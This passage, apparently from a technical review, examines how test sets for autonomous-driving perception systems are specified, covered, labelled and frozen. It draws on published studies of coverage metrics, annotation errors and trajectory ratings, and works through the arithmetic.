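| Fog | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Angle of glare | none, 0, 30, 60 | 4 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark | 3 |
| Share of the sign hidden | none, 10%, 50% | 3 |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe | 3 |

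This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 condition cells. Some may not be viable. If the engineers rule out glare in the dark, that removes 432 cells and leaves 1,296. At 50 images per cell, they would still need 64,800 images of stop signs, and the same number for every other type of sign.

The detector has to find signs up to 80 metres away, but the table does not include distance. Engineers could therefore fill all 1,728 cells with signs photographed from 15 metres and leave the main difficulty, detecting distant signs, untested.

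Paterson and colleagues expect the development data, but not the test set, to be balanced and complete. They consider complete coverage unlikely for most real systems and recommend other forms of verification alongside testing. However, they require the detector to reach an average precision of 0.90 across all the conditions in the table. If the test set has no images for a cell in the table, testing provides no direct evidence that the detector meets the requirement under those conditions.

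### Data sets under ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 has a longer list of properties. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists nine: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. A complete data set covers the defined range of inputs, the safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances of the data. A set without night images, for example, is incomplete if the car will drive at night. Data sets are independent if no information leaks from one to another. Such a leak occurs when neighbouring frames of one video end up in both the training data and the test set.

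The standard also sets out a lifecycle for data sets. Engineers write requirements, design the data set, build it, verify that it meets the requirements, validate that it suits its purpose, and maintain it while the system is in use. The standard recommends safety analyses during the first three stages to identify how the data set could contribute to a hazard. Engineers might find, for instance, that the data set lacks pedestrians at night, and would then add a requirement for them.

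Abbaspour and colleagues illustrate the approach with several requirements for a perception system. One requires the training and validation data to contain at least 10,000 images, all annotated, so a data set with 11,000 images fails if annotators have labelled only 9,500. Another allows at most 70% of a pedestrian to be hidden, so a sample at 70.1% fails. A separate example requires at least 2,200 frames in the real-world test set.

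These requirements are easy to check, but their connection to safety is weak. A camera running at 30 frames a second records 2,200 frames in 73 seconds and 10,000 in under six minutes. In the worked case, reviewers confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the operational design domain, but the case contains no calculation they could use.

The limit on hidden pedestrians could even make a test less informative. A child stepping out from behind a parked van is more than 70% hidden at first, so if engineers apply the limit to the test set, they cannot measure how early the detector finds the child.

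The treatment of shadows is more convincing because a known failure determines which images engineers collect. They know from experience that vision systems mistake shadows for obstacles, so they look for recordings in which this happens, generate further examples in simulation and add both to the test set.

Public data sets offer limited help with coverage. Abbaspour and colleagues reviewed KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, three widely used collections of driving recordings, and found that all three address completeness and representativeness only partially or implicitly. The 1,000 scenes in nuScenes, for example, come from two cities, Boston and Singapore.

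### Covering pairs instead of cells

Since few teams can fill thousands of cells, testers often settle for smaller combinations. In pairwise testing, every level of each condition has to appear at least once with every level of each other condition. For the stop signs, there must be an image with heavy rain and a severely damaged sign, but it doesn't matter how much fog it contains. One image covers 15 pairs at once, because six conditions form 15 pairs, so the number of images falls sharply:

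| Conditions considered together | Combinations to cover | Smallest number of images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 4 |
| 2 | 183 | between 16 and 19 |
| 3 | 847 | at least 64 |
| 6 | 1,728 | 1,728 |

A test set of 19 images can therefore reach 100% pairwise coverage while containing only about 1% of the cells. This is adequate if one or two unusual conditions are enough to make the detector fail. If it fails only when fog, darkness and a half-hidden sign occur together, the test set may miss the failure, because the 19 images may not include that combination. Paterson and colleagues say engineers should deliberately add this combination.

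*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) generalises the idea. Engineers choose a number *k* and decide how many images each combination of *k* conditions needs. Coverage is full when every combination has at least that many. With *k* = 2 and one image per combination, this is pairwise coverage. Engineers could instead require 200 images of half-hidden signs in the dark and only 10 of undamaged signs in normal light. They can also write rules to exclude impossible combinations. Cheng and colleagues built a prototype that generates test cases for a visual object detector, and they express finding the smallest sufficient set as an optimisation problem.

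Counting combinations does not show whether they are realistic. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, used projection coverage to extend a test set of German stop signs. They note that the measure can recommend images with sunshine, snow and a rainbow, because this rare combination would raise coverage the most. Engineers therefore have to filter the recommendations by how likely each combination is and how hard it is to obtain.

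Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues suggest in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps* that engineers cover small combinations in general and larger ones only where safety is at stake. For the stop signs, engineers might cover all pairs, plus every combination of fog, light and hidden area. That adds 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations to the 183 pairs, far fewer than the 847 needed to cover all groups of three.

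### Measuring coverage in recorded drives

Tags on single images cannot describe a course of events, such as a left turn across oncoming traffic. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) therefore classifies whole stretches of driving. It cuts each drive into segments, such as one passage through a junction, and defines features by logical formulas that a program can check. For example, a segment contains a crossing pedestrian if at some moment a pedestrian is in the car's lane and at most 10 metres ahead. It arranges the features in a tree, which excludes impossible combinations such as a lane change on a single-lane road. Each remaining combination is a scenario class, and coverage is the fraction of these classes that occur in the recordings.

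Schallau and colleagues tried this on 100 simulated drives of five minutes each, choosing the map, weather and time of day at random and placing up to 200 vehicles on the road. By treating each vehicle in turn as the test car, they obtained 113,767 segments, or 1,104 hours of driving. Coverage fell as they combined more features:

| Features | Share of scenario classes observed |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
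| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Crossing pedestrians in different surroundings | over 90% |
| Other road users | 72% |
| Roads and road users together | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

With all features included, 3,702 classes never occurred. That was too many to inspect usefully, so the researchers looked for pairs of features that never appeared together. One was a yield sign and heavy traffic. The maps had only one junction with a yield sign, on a small side road where heavy traffic was unlikely. A finding like this is more useful than the percentage because engineers can decide whether the combination matters and where to record it.

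The data are less varied than the 1,104 hours suggest. The simulated drives lasted just over eight hours in total and contain only 100 random choices of weather and time of day, regardless of how many cars were on the road. A class also counts as covered if it appears in a single segment. When the researchers combined roads and road users, 15 of the 175 observed classes accounted for three quarters of the segments.

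A database of scenarios can be inadequate in another way, because the engineers who built it may have overlooked events in their own recordings. Four metrics by de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, address both this problem and coverage of the operational design domain. For the latter they use tags:

Coverage(*n*) = Σ min(*n*, N(*L*, *C*)) / (*n* × number of tags × number of categories)

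The sum runs over every tag *L* and every scenario category *C*. N(*L*, *C*) is the number of scenarios in category *C* that carry tag *L*, such as scenarios where another car cuts in and a truck is present. Engineers choose *n*, the number of scenarios they want for each combination. Taking the minimum prevents a surplus in one combination from compensating for a shortage in another.

The other three metrics measure how much of the recordings the scenarios account for:

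- Time-based coverage is the share of moments that belong to at least one scenario.
- Actor-based coverage is the share of relevant road users, such as all vehicles within a certain distance, that take part in at least one scenario.
- Actor-over-time coverage also takes into account how long they take part while they are relevant.

De Gelder and colleagues applied the metrics to HighD, a collection of drone recordings from six places on German motorways, using 10 categories and 18 tags. Tag coverage was 100% for *n* = 10 but lower for larger values. For example, the test car changed lanes with a vehicle behind it while a surrounding vehicle moved to the right in only 12 scenarios, so this combination gets 12% of its possible score for *n* = 100.

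Time-based coverage was about 75%. In the remaining moments, there were no other vehicles or none that fitted a category. The researchers point out that adding a category, "no leading vehicle", would raise the figure to 100%, and this would require no new recordings. The score also depends on the program that finds the scenarios, since false detections can raise it.

None of the 18 tags concerns weather or light. The tag coverage of 100% therefore provides no evidence about rain or darkness.

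### Distinguishing missing data from poor performance

If a test set contains few images of some condition, the detector may still perform well there. The method that Moustafa and colleagues published in 2025 separates the two questions. Engineers divide the data into subgroups, such as red cars in a city, and compare each subgroup's share of the data with its share of the operational design domain. They also check whether each class of object is common enough within the subgroup and whether the images are varied enough. Then they test the detector on each subgroup. Its performance is acceptable if

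P(*s* ≥ *τ* | *o*) ≥ 1 − *α*,

where *s* is the detector's performance, *τ* the required level, *o* the subgroup and 1 − *α* the confidence the engineers demand.

A detector can fail this condition because the test set has too few relevant images or because its recall is too low. Suppose the required recall is 0.95 and the test set contains 20 wheelchair users at night, of whom the detector finds 18. A detector with a true recall of 0.95 would do this badly or worse about a quarter of the time, so the result doesn't show whether the detector meets the requirement. Moustafa and colleagues call this a data gap, and the remedy is to collect more test images. If the detector finds 1,800 out of 2,000, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. This is a confirmed performance gap, and the developers have to improve the detector.

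The method fills gaps with synthetic images, first to test the detector and then to retrain it. Moustafa and colleagues present it as a concept and report no experiments, so it remains open whether synthetic images expose the same weaknesses as real ones.

Their claim that small errors in rare subgroups can significantly raise the overall risk is also doubtful, because their formula multiplies the risk in each subgroup by its frequency. If a subgroup makes up 0.1% of encounters and the detector misses every pedestrian in it, the overall miss rate rises by at most 0.1 percentage points. An overall average is therefore a poor way to find such failures.

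### Mirroring the road or concentrating on hard cases

The same arithmetic applies to any test set that contains conditions in the proportions found on the road. Cappi and colleagues nevertheless recommend these proportions for measuring how a system will perform in operation. Paterson and colleagues instead expect the test set to contain a disproportionate number of difficult but realistic cases, and they advise engineers to collect it with an "adversarial mindset".

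Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in ordinary conditions and 30% in fog at night, and that 1% of all encounters with pedestrians take place in fog at night. Two test sets of 10,000 encounters would give very different results:

| | Set that mirrors the road | Set with half its encounters in fog at night |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters in fog at night | 100 | 5,000 |
| Pedestrians missed in fog at night | 30 | 1,500 |
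| Pedestrians missed in other conditions | 99 | 50 |
| Overall miss rate | 1.29% | 15.5% |

The first set gives the correct miss rate for the road. But if the requirement were a miss rate below 2%, the detector would pass despite missing almost a third of pedestrians in fog at night. The engineers would also have only 30 such misses to study. The second set gives them 1,500, but its overall rate of 15.5% does not describe any actual road. They could estimate the road's miss rate from this set only if they knew how common each condition is.

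A single pass mark does not work well with a set of hard cases, because the overall score depends on the mix of cases and a team could raise it by adding easy images. A threshold of 0.90 on such a set is meaningful only if the team fixes the mix in advance or applies the threshold to each condition separately, as Kuwajima and colleagues do with their error limits.

Sahu and Carlan favour hard cases most strongly. They define a good test set as one that exposes defects, and they expect the model's score to fall when they add images, as it did in both of their case studies, on stop signs and railway tracks. The drop shows that the new images are harder for the model, but not that they resemble what the system will meet in operation, since images with unrealistic noise could lower the score just as much.

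Cappi and colleagues offer the most practical solution. The main test data follow the proportions expected in operation, and additional tests cover situations that experts consider difficult, such as noisy images or poor visibility. If engineers report the two sets of results separately, the main test estimates performance on the road, and they can compare the result for each difficult situation with the limit derived from its hazard.

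### Conditions missing from the list

*SCOUT* (2025), a framework for assessing scenario coverage, defines coverage as the degree to which a data set includes all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards in the operational design domain. Engineers cannot calculate this because, as *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges, they cannot enumerate every conceivable driving situation. In practice, they measure coverage of the conditions that someone thought to list.

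The omitted situations can be quite ordinary. Schallau and colleagues left out roadworks because their simulator had none, so their 100% coverage of roads, lanes and signs does not include a lane closed by cones. The stop-sign table includes rain and fog but not snow. A lorry carrying stop signs to a building site fits none of the table's six conditions, so a detector could perform well in all 1,728 cells and still make the car brake behind that lorry.

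*Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* replaces named obstacles with plain cubes of various sizes and records whether the car stops safely or crashes, so the tester does not have to think of a sofa or a fallen tree in advance. But a detector trained on photographs may respond differently to a cube than to a sofa of the same size, and cubes do not help with weather or unusual behaviour that the tester has not listed.

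The operational design domain can itself be incomplete. De Gelder and colleagues distinguish it from the target operational domain, the conditions a car encounters in use. They leave it to future research to measure how well the design domain covers the target domain. If a city introduces a new type of delivery robot, a test set can still cover the whole design domain as written and contain none of these robots.

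Adding a condition to the list also lowers the coverage percentage. If engineers add snow, with four levels from none to heavy, to the stop-sign table, the number of cells rises from 1,728 to 6,912. A test set without snow that filled every cell of the old table fills 25% of the new one. Assessors therefore cannot compare coverage percentages from two teams without comparing their lists of conditions.

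## How people produce the reference answers

A list of conditions determines which images go into a test set, but someone must label each image with the correct answer before it can be used to test a detector. Scoring software counts every mismatch between the label and the detector's output as the detector's error, even when the annotator made the mistake. AMLAS therefore calls for accurate labels, but its example, a box that contains the whole stop sign, covers only a small part of what annotators have to decide.

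### From written instructions to a finished label

Labelling starts with an annotation specification, the written instructions on what to label and how. *Annotation Instructions*, a customer guide from the labelling company Kognic, gives the example of a customer who asks for labels on cars and pedestrians, with side mirrors left out of the boxes around cars. Such details can affect safety. A planner that relies on these boxes has to leave extra room for mirrors when it passes a parked car.

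The work then typically goes through five steps:

1. Annotators train on example images and discuss their mistakes with someone who knows the specification.
2. In the first pass, an annotator draws the boxes and assigns the classes.
3. For a second opinion, another annotator labels the same images independently or reviews the first annotator's boxes.
4. An experienced annotator or an engineer adjudicates, which means settling the cases where the two disagree.
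5. Auditors check a sample of the finished labels.

With two independent passes, one can also estimate how many pedestrians both annotators missed. Suppose each labels 900 pedestrians, and 850 of these are the same, so together they found 950. The second annotator found 850 of the first annotator's 900, or 94.4%. If the second annotator found the same share of all pedestrians in the images, there are about 900 / 0.944 = 953, and about 3 have no label. But this assumes that the two annotators miss pedestrians independently. If both tend to miss someone in dark clothes under a tree, the estimate is too low.

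Annotators can agree well with one another and still miss many objects. For *BMD-45* (2026), a data set of vehicles in traffic-camera images, three to nine annotators labelled each image and agreed well on the vehicles' classes. But when the researchers compared the combined labels with experts' labels, they found a false-negative rate of 15.7% and a false-positive rate of 5.9%. The annotators started from pre-drawn boxes, which may have led them to overlook vehicles without one.

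Quality checks on labels are often poorly documented. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Scale AI labelled nuScenes, the driving data set from Boston and Singapore, using several rounds of undocumented quality checks. The nuScenes team then checked every object's track itself and found several missing labels by watching videos with the boxes drawn in. Scale AI also offers customers a command that starts follow-up tasks while skipping an audit they had originally required. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence that the audits took place, not just a description of the process.

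### Deciding what the detector should notice

Annotators often have to make a choice that depends on what the system is for. For example, a parked car might hide the lower half of a pedestrian whose whole body would fill a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high. Waymo draws its camera boxes around only the visible parts of an object, so its box would be 40 by 50 pixels. Under a rule like the AMLAS one for stop signs, the box would cover the whole body. The intersection over union of the two boxes is 2,000 / 4,000 = 0.5. If engineers train a detector under one rule and test it under the other, a box that follows the training rule exactly would barely pass at a threshold of 0.5. If slightly more of the body were hidden, the same correct detection would count as one missed detection and one false detection.

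Whether labellers draw the box around the whole pedestrian or only the visible part also affects the estimated distance. Some systems assume that the bottom edge of a box touches the road. Suppose the camera is 1.4 metres above the road and the pedestrian, 20 metres away, is visible only from 0.9 metres upwards. If the box covers only the visible part, such a system would place the pedestrian at 20 × 1.4 / (1.4 − 0.9) = 56 metres. The car would then brake far too late, even though the box describes the image accurately.

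Annotators also need rules for reflections and posters. CAM2's *Image Labeling Guidelines*, written for general image recognition, tell annotators to label objects in mirrors and in photorealistic posters, but to treat reflections on glass as hiding the objects behind it. In a driving test, the poster rule would give a label to a life-size photograph of a woman on the side of a bus, and a detector that rightly ignored the photograph would be scored as missing a detection. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) relabelled pedestrians in the driving data set KITTI and avoided this problem by asking annotators whether each object was a real human.

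Reflections in mirrors are harder to label. A convex mirror at a blind junction can show a child before the car reaches the corner, but the child is not standing where the reflection appears. If annotators draw a box around the reflection, the detector must report a pedestrian in the wrong place to match the label, and if they leave it unlabelled, the detector gets no credit for finding the child.

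Rasch and Pai (2026) set out rules for many such cases in *MicroVision*, a Swedish data set of pedestrians, cyclists and e-scooter riders. Someone waiting on a bicycle at a red light is a cyclist, while someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian plus a separate bicycle. Seated people count as pedestrians, whereas KITTI has a separate class for them, so a man sitting on the kerb affects pedestrian recall in MicroVision but not in KITTI. The boxes include backpacks but leave out buggies, so a detector could match the labels perfectly without ever reporting a buggy, even though a car must avoid hitting one.

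Each of these rules is a decision about what the system must detect. If the specification doesn't contain a rule, individual annotators make the decision, often without knowing which hazard it affects.

### Annotation problems in automotive companies

Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) studied how companies handle these decisions. They interviewed 20 people from six companies and four research institutes in Europe, in 19 sessions that produced over 50 hours of transcripts. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* classifies the errors, and *RE for AI in Practice* (2025) examines the requirements that annotators work from. Both papers list the same interviewees, so any agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

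For the paper on errors, the researchers coded about 1,050 passages and identified 18 types of problem, of which six concern completeness, five accuracy and seven consistency. Some are errors in the labels, such as wrong classes and badly placed boxes. Others are weaknesses in the process that lead to such errors. For example, requirements lose detail on their way from the car maker through suppliers to the annotators, who often don't know what the labels are for. One participant objected to 140-page guidelines. Another described a project whose guidelines never defined which pedestrians were "relevant", so annotators interpreted the word differently. Waymo and Google Brain addressed relevance in 2022 by releasing labels that mark the road users who influence a human driver's behaviour.

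The paper on requirements describes five challenges: rare cases, ambiguity, changing requirements, inconsistency and limited resources. Rare cases came up in 16 of the 19 interviews. One participant pointed out that guidelines cannot both be concise and cover every detail. Ambiguity can arise even with ordinary people, such as a construction worker who may or may not count as a pedestrian.

One participant reported that under time pressure, manual checks fell from 10% of the labels to 5%. Suppose 40 labels in a set of 10,000 contain the same mistake, such as scooter riders labelled as pedestrians. The probability that a random sample misses all 40 is about 1.5% (0.9⁴⁰) if it covers 10% of the labels, and about 13% (0.95⁴⁰) if it covers 5%. Auditors also have to search whole images, because a sample of existing labels cannot include pedestrians that nobody labelled.

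The participants suggested that teams try out the guidelines on a small batch and revise them where annotators struggle, refer unclear cases to a domain expert and record the answer, and pay bonuses for accuracy. They also suggested recording which version of the guidelines each batch followed, which seems especially important for a test set. If the rule for scooter riders changes halfway through, some labels follow the old rule, and without a version record engineers have to search the whole set for them.

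These remedies are based on the opinions of experienced people, and neither paper measures whether they reduce errors. The classification also leaves out problems that came up three times or fewer, though the researchers acknowledge that some rarely mentioned problems matter in practice, including annotators' fatigue and poor pre-drawn labels. The practitioners Habibullah and colleagues interviewed also found it hard to specify annotations, so the difficulty is probably common, at least in Europe. But interviews cannot establish how many labels in a test set are wrong.

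### Measured label errors and disagreement

Researchers measure label errors by labelling the same images again more carefully and comparing the results. *Pervasive label errors in test sets destabilize machine learning benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) drew attention to errors in general machine learning test sets. Later work has examined driving data.

Penquitt and colleagues (2025) relabelled the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which had 896 pedestrian labels. Several annotators searched each image for people. For each box, 11 annotators said whether it contained a real human and 11 said what the person was doing, with more answers collected for doubtful cases. The researchers used the answers to calculate the probability that each box contained a pedestrian. They found 228 pedestrians without a label and 156 whose boxes fitted badly. This count excludes boxes less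 than 25 pixels high and areas that KITTI marks as "don't care". The number of unlabelled pedestrians ranged from 42 to 683, depending on the minimum size, the required probability and the treatment of these areas.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to all common classes in KITTI and to three other data sets: Cityscapes, which contains street scenes, and Pascal VOC and COCO, which contain everyday photographs. The table gives the errors as a percentage of the original number of labels. "Clear" objects are at least 40 pixels high and have a probability of at least 0.8.

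| Data set | Objects without a label | Clear objects without a label | Clear objects with a badly placed box |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 57.4% | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| Cityscapes | 8.4% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| Pascal VOC | 11.6% | 2.4% | 4.1% |
| COCO | 44.1% | 7.3% | 9.5% |

Wrong class labels were much rarer, at 1.2% of labels for clear objects in KITTI and 0.3% or less in the other three. The difference between the first two columns comes from both human error and labelling rules, since the new labels include distant objects in areas that KITTI's annotators deliberately left out.

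The lower figures in the "clear" columns provide no evidence about labels at the distance where the car has to decide whether to stop. With a camera whose focal length is 720 pixels, a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall appears 40 pixels high at about 31 metres. At 50 metres, where Gauerhof and colleagues required their detector to recognise pedestrians, the same person is only about 24 pixels high.

Even careful relabelling missed some objects. Experts searched samples of the images for all visible objects and found that the original KITTI labels missed 41.5% of them and the new labels missed 11.6%. For Cityscapes, the share missed fell from 11.1% to 3.8%. These rates are far higher than the miss rates that engineers might want to demonstrate for a detector.

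Annotators also disagree most about small objects. Rasch and Pai had three people independently label 258 images and used Cohen's kappa to measure their agreement on classes. Kappa corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.963 for large objects and 0.783 for small ones. For small pedestrians, the annotators' boxes had an average intersection over union of 0.857. Since careful annotators differ this much, a test that requires an overlap of 0.9 would partly measure their habits. The 0.857 average covers only pairs of boxes that overlapped by more than 0.5, so a pedestrian whom only one annotator noticed does not lower it.

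A majority vote hides such disagreement. If 5 of 11 annotators think a dim shape is a pedestrian, the vote produces no label, and the test would count it as an error if a detector reported the shape. For a braking system, it seems safer to report the results for doubtful cases separately.

### What label errors do to a score

Suppose a test set has 10,000 pedestrian labels, and 100 of them (1%) are spurious because an annotator mistook a shadow or a coat stand for a person. The detector misses 0.1% of the 9,900 real pedestrians, or about 10. It also correctly detects no one at the 100 spurious labels, but these count as missed detections. The measured miss rate is therefore (10 + 100) / 10,000 = 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

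Engineers can correct this with fairly little effort by checking the 110 reported misses and removing the spurious labels. They should check a sample of images where the detector appears to have done well with the same care, because examining only the reported misses removes errors that lower the detector's score and keeps those that raise it. They should finish the corrections before they freeze the test set.

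Overlooked pedestrians can distort the result in the other direction. Suppose all 10,000 labels are correct, but the images contain another 100 pedestrians whom the annotators missed. The effect depends on whether the detector misses the same people:

| Label errors | Real pedestrians | Pedestrians the detector misses | Measured miss rate | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 spurious labels | 9,900 | 10 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
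| 100 overlooked people, all found by the detector | 10,100 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 overlooked people, 90 also missed by the detector | 10,100 | 100 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

In the last row, the detector is ten times worse than the test indicates, and nothing in the results shows this. The detector does find 10 of the unlabelled people, but the test counts them as false detections.

This case is realistic because annotators and detectors both have trouble with small, dark and half-hidden people. A detector also learns from its training labels which objects to leave out. Penquitt and colleagues' 2026 results for KITTI suggest how large this effect can be. The average precision of RT-DETR-L, a detector trained on the original labels, fell from 78.5% on those labels to 27.3% on the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2% to 39.4% and overtook it, although the researchers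 describe the ranking of detectors as largely stable across the data sets. Much of the drop probably comes from the change in labelling rules, but a test that followed the old rules could not have revealed it.

Teams can search for missing labels by having people review every detector box that matches no label. In the 2025 study, the new KITTI labels revealed 330 missing or badly placed pedestrian labels under the criteria used for this comparison. One detector's unmatched boxes led to 186 of these errors and another's led to 260, so this method missed up to 44% of them. Under looser criteria, it missed up to 66%. In the 2026 study, reviewing every unmatched box from Grounding DINO would have uncovered over 99% of the known errors in Cityscapes, but only 1.5% of those boxes, about one in 67, pointed to a real error.

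Penquitt and colleagues concluded in 2025 that low-quality relabelling can add more errors than it removes. They found that the cheapest method, asking 11 people only whether a box contained a pedestrian, introduced several hundred new errors.

### Labels from lidar, models and simulators

A label is most useful for testing when its errors have different causes from the detector's. This is hard to achieve when people label from camera images, because glare that hides a pedestrian from the detector often hides them from the annotator too. But annotators have the advantage of being able to step through the video and recognise someone who becomes visible only later.

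Lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, provides a more independent view because it works in the dark. Annotators for nuScenes used lidar and camera data together to draw three-dimensional boxes around objects. The team then discarded every box that contained no lidar or radar points, reasoning that the object was probably hidden or far away. If a camera-based detector finds a distant pedestrian whose box was discarded, the test counts a false detection, but a lidar-based detector that misses the same pedestrian is not penalized. Lidar-assisted labels are therefore a better check on camera-based detectors than on lidar-based ones.

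The labels can also be an unfair test of a camera-only detector. Fong and colleagues note that some labelled objects are visible to the lidar or radar but not to the camera, so the detector cannot find them. Engineers could mark these objects and report them separately, but they should not simply delete them, because a pedestrian hidden from the camera may still be a hazard that calls for another sensor.

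Lidar labels have further sources of error. If the camera and lidar are slightly out of alignment, every box shifts in the image. The nuScenes labels are half a second apart, in which time a car at 60 km/h travels about 8 metres. Software interpolated some of the boxes, and an interpolated box may be in the wrong place if a pedestrian stops abruptly. Errors can also spread to other labels. Waymo derived the motion of individual lidar points from tracked boxes, so a badly tracked box gives all its points the wrong motion.

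To save time, many teams have a model propose labels and ask people to check them. Rasch and Pai did this for MicroVision. A model labelled a batch of images, three people corrected the labels, and the researchers retrained the model on the corrections before the next batch. At the end, they compared a model's predictions with all the labels and reviewed the differences. This comparison reveals an object that either the model or the people missed, but not one that both missed.

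People also tend to accept what the model proposes. An expert interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues described annotators who trusted their tools too much and "rubber-stamped" the labels. Penquitt and colleagues measured the effect in 2026 by collecting answers for the same objects with and without a proposed class. Proposing a class raised the share of annotators who chose it by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects in COCO and 6.1 points in Cityscapes, but had no such effect in KITTI. The bias therefore seems to depend on how ambiguous the objects are.

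These measurements concern the class of an object that already has a box. A missing box may be a greater risk, because the checker then has nothing to accept or reject. If the model that proposes labels was trained on the same data as the detector under test, both may overlook the same people. A team can reduce this risk by using a proposal model trained on different data and by having people search some images before they see any proposals.

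In a simulator, the software places every pedestrian and can record the exact position, so the labels don't depend on annotators who may get tired or overlook someone. Engineers still have to decide how to turn this information into labels. *Instance Segmentation in CARLA* (Lyssenko, 2021) compared two ways of deriving pedestrians' distances in the driving simulator CARLA, one from bounding boxes and one from the exact outline of each person. For several pedestrians, the results differed by more than 20 metres, even with the best possible boxes.

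The larger weakness of simulated data is that the images can be unrealistic. Even with a correct label, an unrealistic image provides little evidence of how the detector will handle wet coats, worn road markings or a dirty lens. If the developers also trained the detector on images from the same simulator, it may have learned to rely on artificial textures, which would raise its test score.

### Rating trajectories instead of labelling objects

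For a system that computes a trajectory directly from camera images, the simplest reference answer is the path the car took in the recording. Engineers can measure how far the system's trajectory deviates from that path. But a driver behind a cyclist may reasonably wait or overtake, and this measure penalises whichever option the recorded driver did not choose.

The measure is also a poor guide to how well a system drives. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares the average deviation from the recorded path with scores from a simulator in which the system controls the car. The rank correlation was −0.36 and not statistically significant. One system, UniAD, had the smallest deviation in its group but the second-worst driving score.

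Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, a Waymo data set for end-to-end driving, therefore use human ratings. The data set contains 4,021 recordings of 20 seconds each, chosen for rare situations such as animals on the road or a scooter falling over. People label a recording in three steps:

1. They watch the whole video and select the critical moment, when the event becomes visible and the car starts to respond.
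2. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible trajectories for the next five seconds. Software narrows these down to usually fewer than 12, and the raters choose three, including at least one good one.
3. The raters score each of the three from 0 to 10. They start at 10 and deduct two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. They may deduct more when several faults occur together.

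The scale deducts too little for danger. Under the standard deductions, a trajectory with a single safety fault gets 8 points, even if the fault is a collision. That is as many as a trajectory that brakes unnecessarily and makes slow progress, and more than the 6 points that Xu and colleagues consider the minimum for a safe and feasible trajectory.

To score a system, engineers compare its trajectory with the three rated ones after three and five seconds. They divide the forward and sideways deviations by the permitted tolerances and call the larger result *r*. With *s* for the human rating, the score is

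*s* × 0.1ᵉ, where *e* = max(*r* − 1, 0).

They take the best score among the three trajectories, average it over the two moments and set any result below 4 to 4. At 40 km/h, the tolerance after three seconds is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres forwards. Suppose a trajectory rated 10 passes a cyclist with a gap of 0.8 metres. A system that drives 0.9 metres closer to the cyclist would hit them, but it stays within the tolerance and gets 10 at that moment. A sideways deviation of 1.5 metres reduces the score to 3.2, even if the car moves away from the cyclist. Because of the minimum of 4, a harmless trajectory that resembles none of the three can get the same final score as one that ends in a crash.

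Human ratings can also share errors with the system under test. The model that generates the candidate trajectories uses Waymo's own object detections. If these omit a mattress on the road, the model may not generate a candidate that steers around it. The raters can see what the other road users did next, so they may mark down a cautious trajectory as unnecessary braking when it was sensible given what was visible at the time.

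People also disagree about what good driving is. For *CoLT-Drive* (2026), three annotators listed all acceptable actions for scenes with an obstacle. Before they discussed their answers, their lists differed in 20.7% of scenes with living obstacles and 18.7% with nonliving ones. Even one extra action on one list counted as a disagreement. In some scenes, staying in the lane cautiously, steering around the obstacle and stopping were all defensible.

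Some researchers remove cases without a clear preferred answer. In *DriveJudge* (2026), the language model GPT-4 chose the better trajectory in each pair, and people verified the choice. The researchers then discarded pairs without a clear preference, which left 862. This makes the reference answers more consistent, but the test no longer covers situations where people struggle to decide what the car should do.

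## Why the test set is fixed before development

A team can turn a failed test into a passed one without improving the detector, for instance by removing difficult images, changing a labelling rule or relaxing the pass mark. The usual safeguard is to fix the test before development starts. This involves four separate decisions:

- the specification, meaning which conditions the test set has to contain, in what numbers, and which recordings are unusable
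- the recordings
- the labels
- the pass thresholds, such as a miss rate of at most 4%

The team can settle the specification and the thresholds before collecting any driving data. Kuwajima and colleagues want developer and customer to agree on the test data at the start, and Cappi and colleagues call for a rigorous specification before data collection begins. In AMLAS, engineers derive the thresholds, then collect the data, then train the model. Recording and labelling take longer, and developers may start training their first models before the annotators finish. This does little harm as long as the recordings and labels are final before anyone scores a candidate model on them.

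### Decisions made after the results are in

When a team sets thresholds late, they tend to move towards whatever the model achieves, and a pass is then no evidence of safety. A late specification also lets the team drop hard cases as unfair. Suppose a detector misses 100 of 2,000 pedestrians, or 5%. Reviewers check the misses and remove 40 people who were so poorly lit or well hidden that no detector could be expected to find them. The miss rate falls to 60 out of 1,960, or 3.1%. Each removal may be defensible, but the reviewers never checked the 1,900 pedestrians the detector found for people who were equally hard to see. If there were 160 of them, removing both groups would give a miss rate of 60 out of 1,800, or 3.3%.

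Even this fairer figure no longer covers pedestrians in dark clothes, whom the car will still meet. If the team had written the exclusion into the specification beforehand, an assessor could have checked it against the hazard analysis. Cappi and colleagues recommend removing outliers, but they define these as data irrelevant to operation, and pedestrians in dark clothes are relevant.

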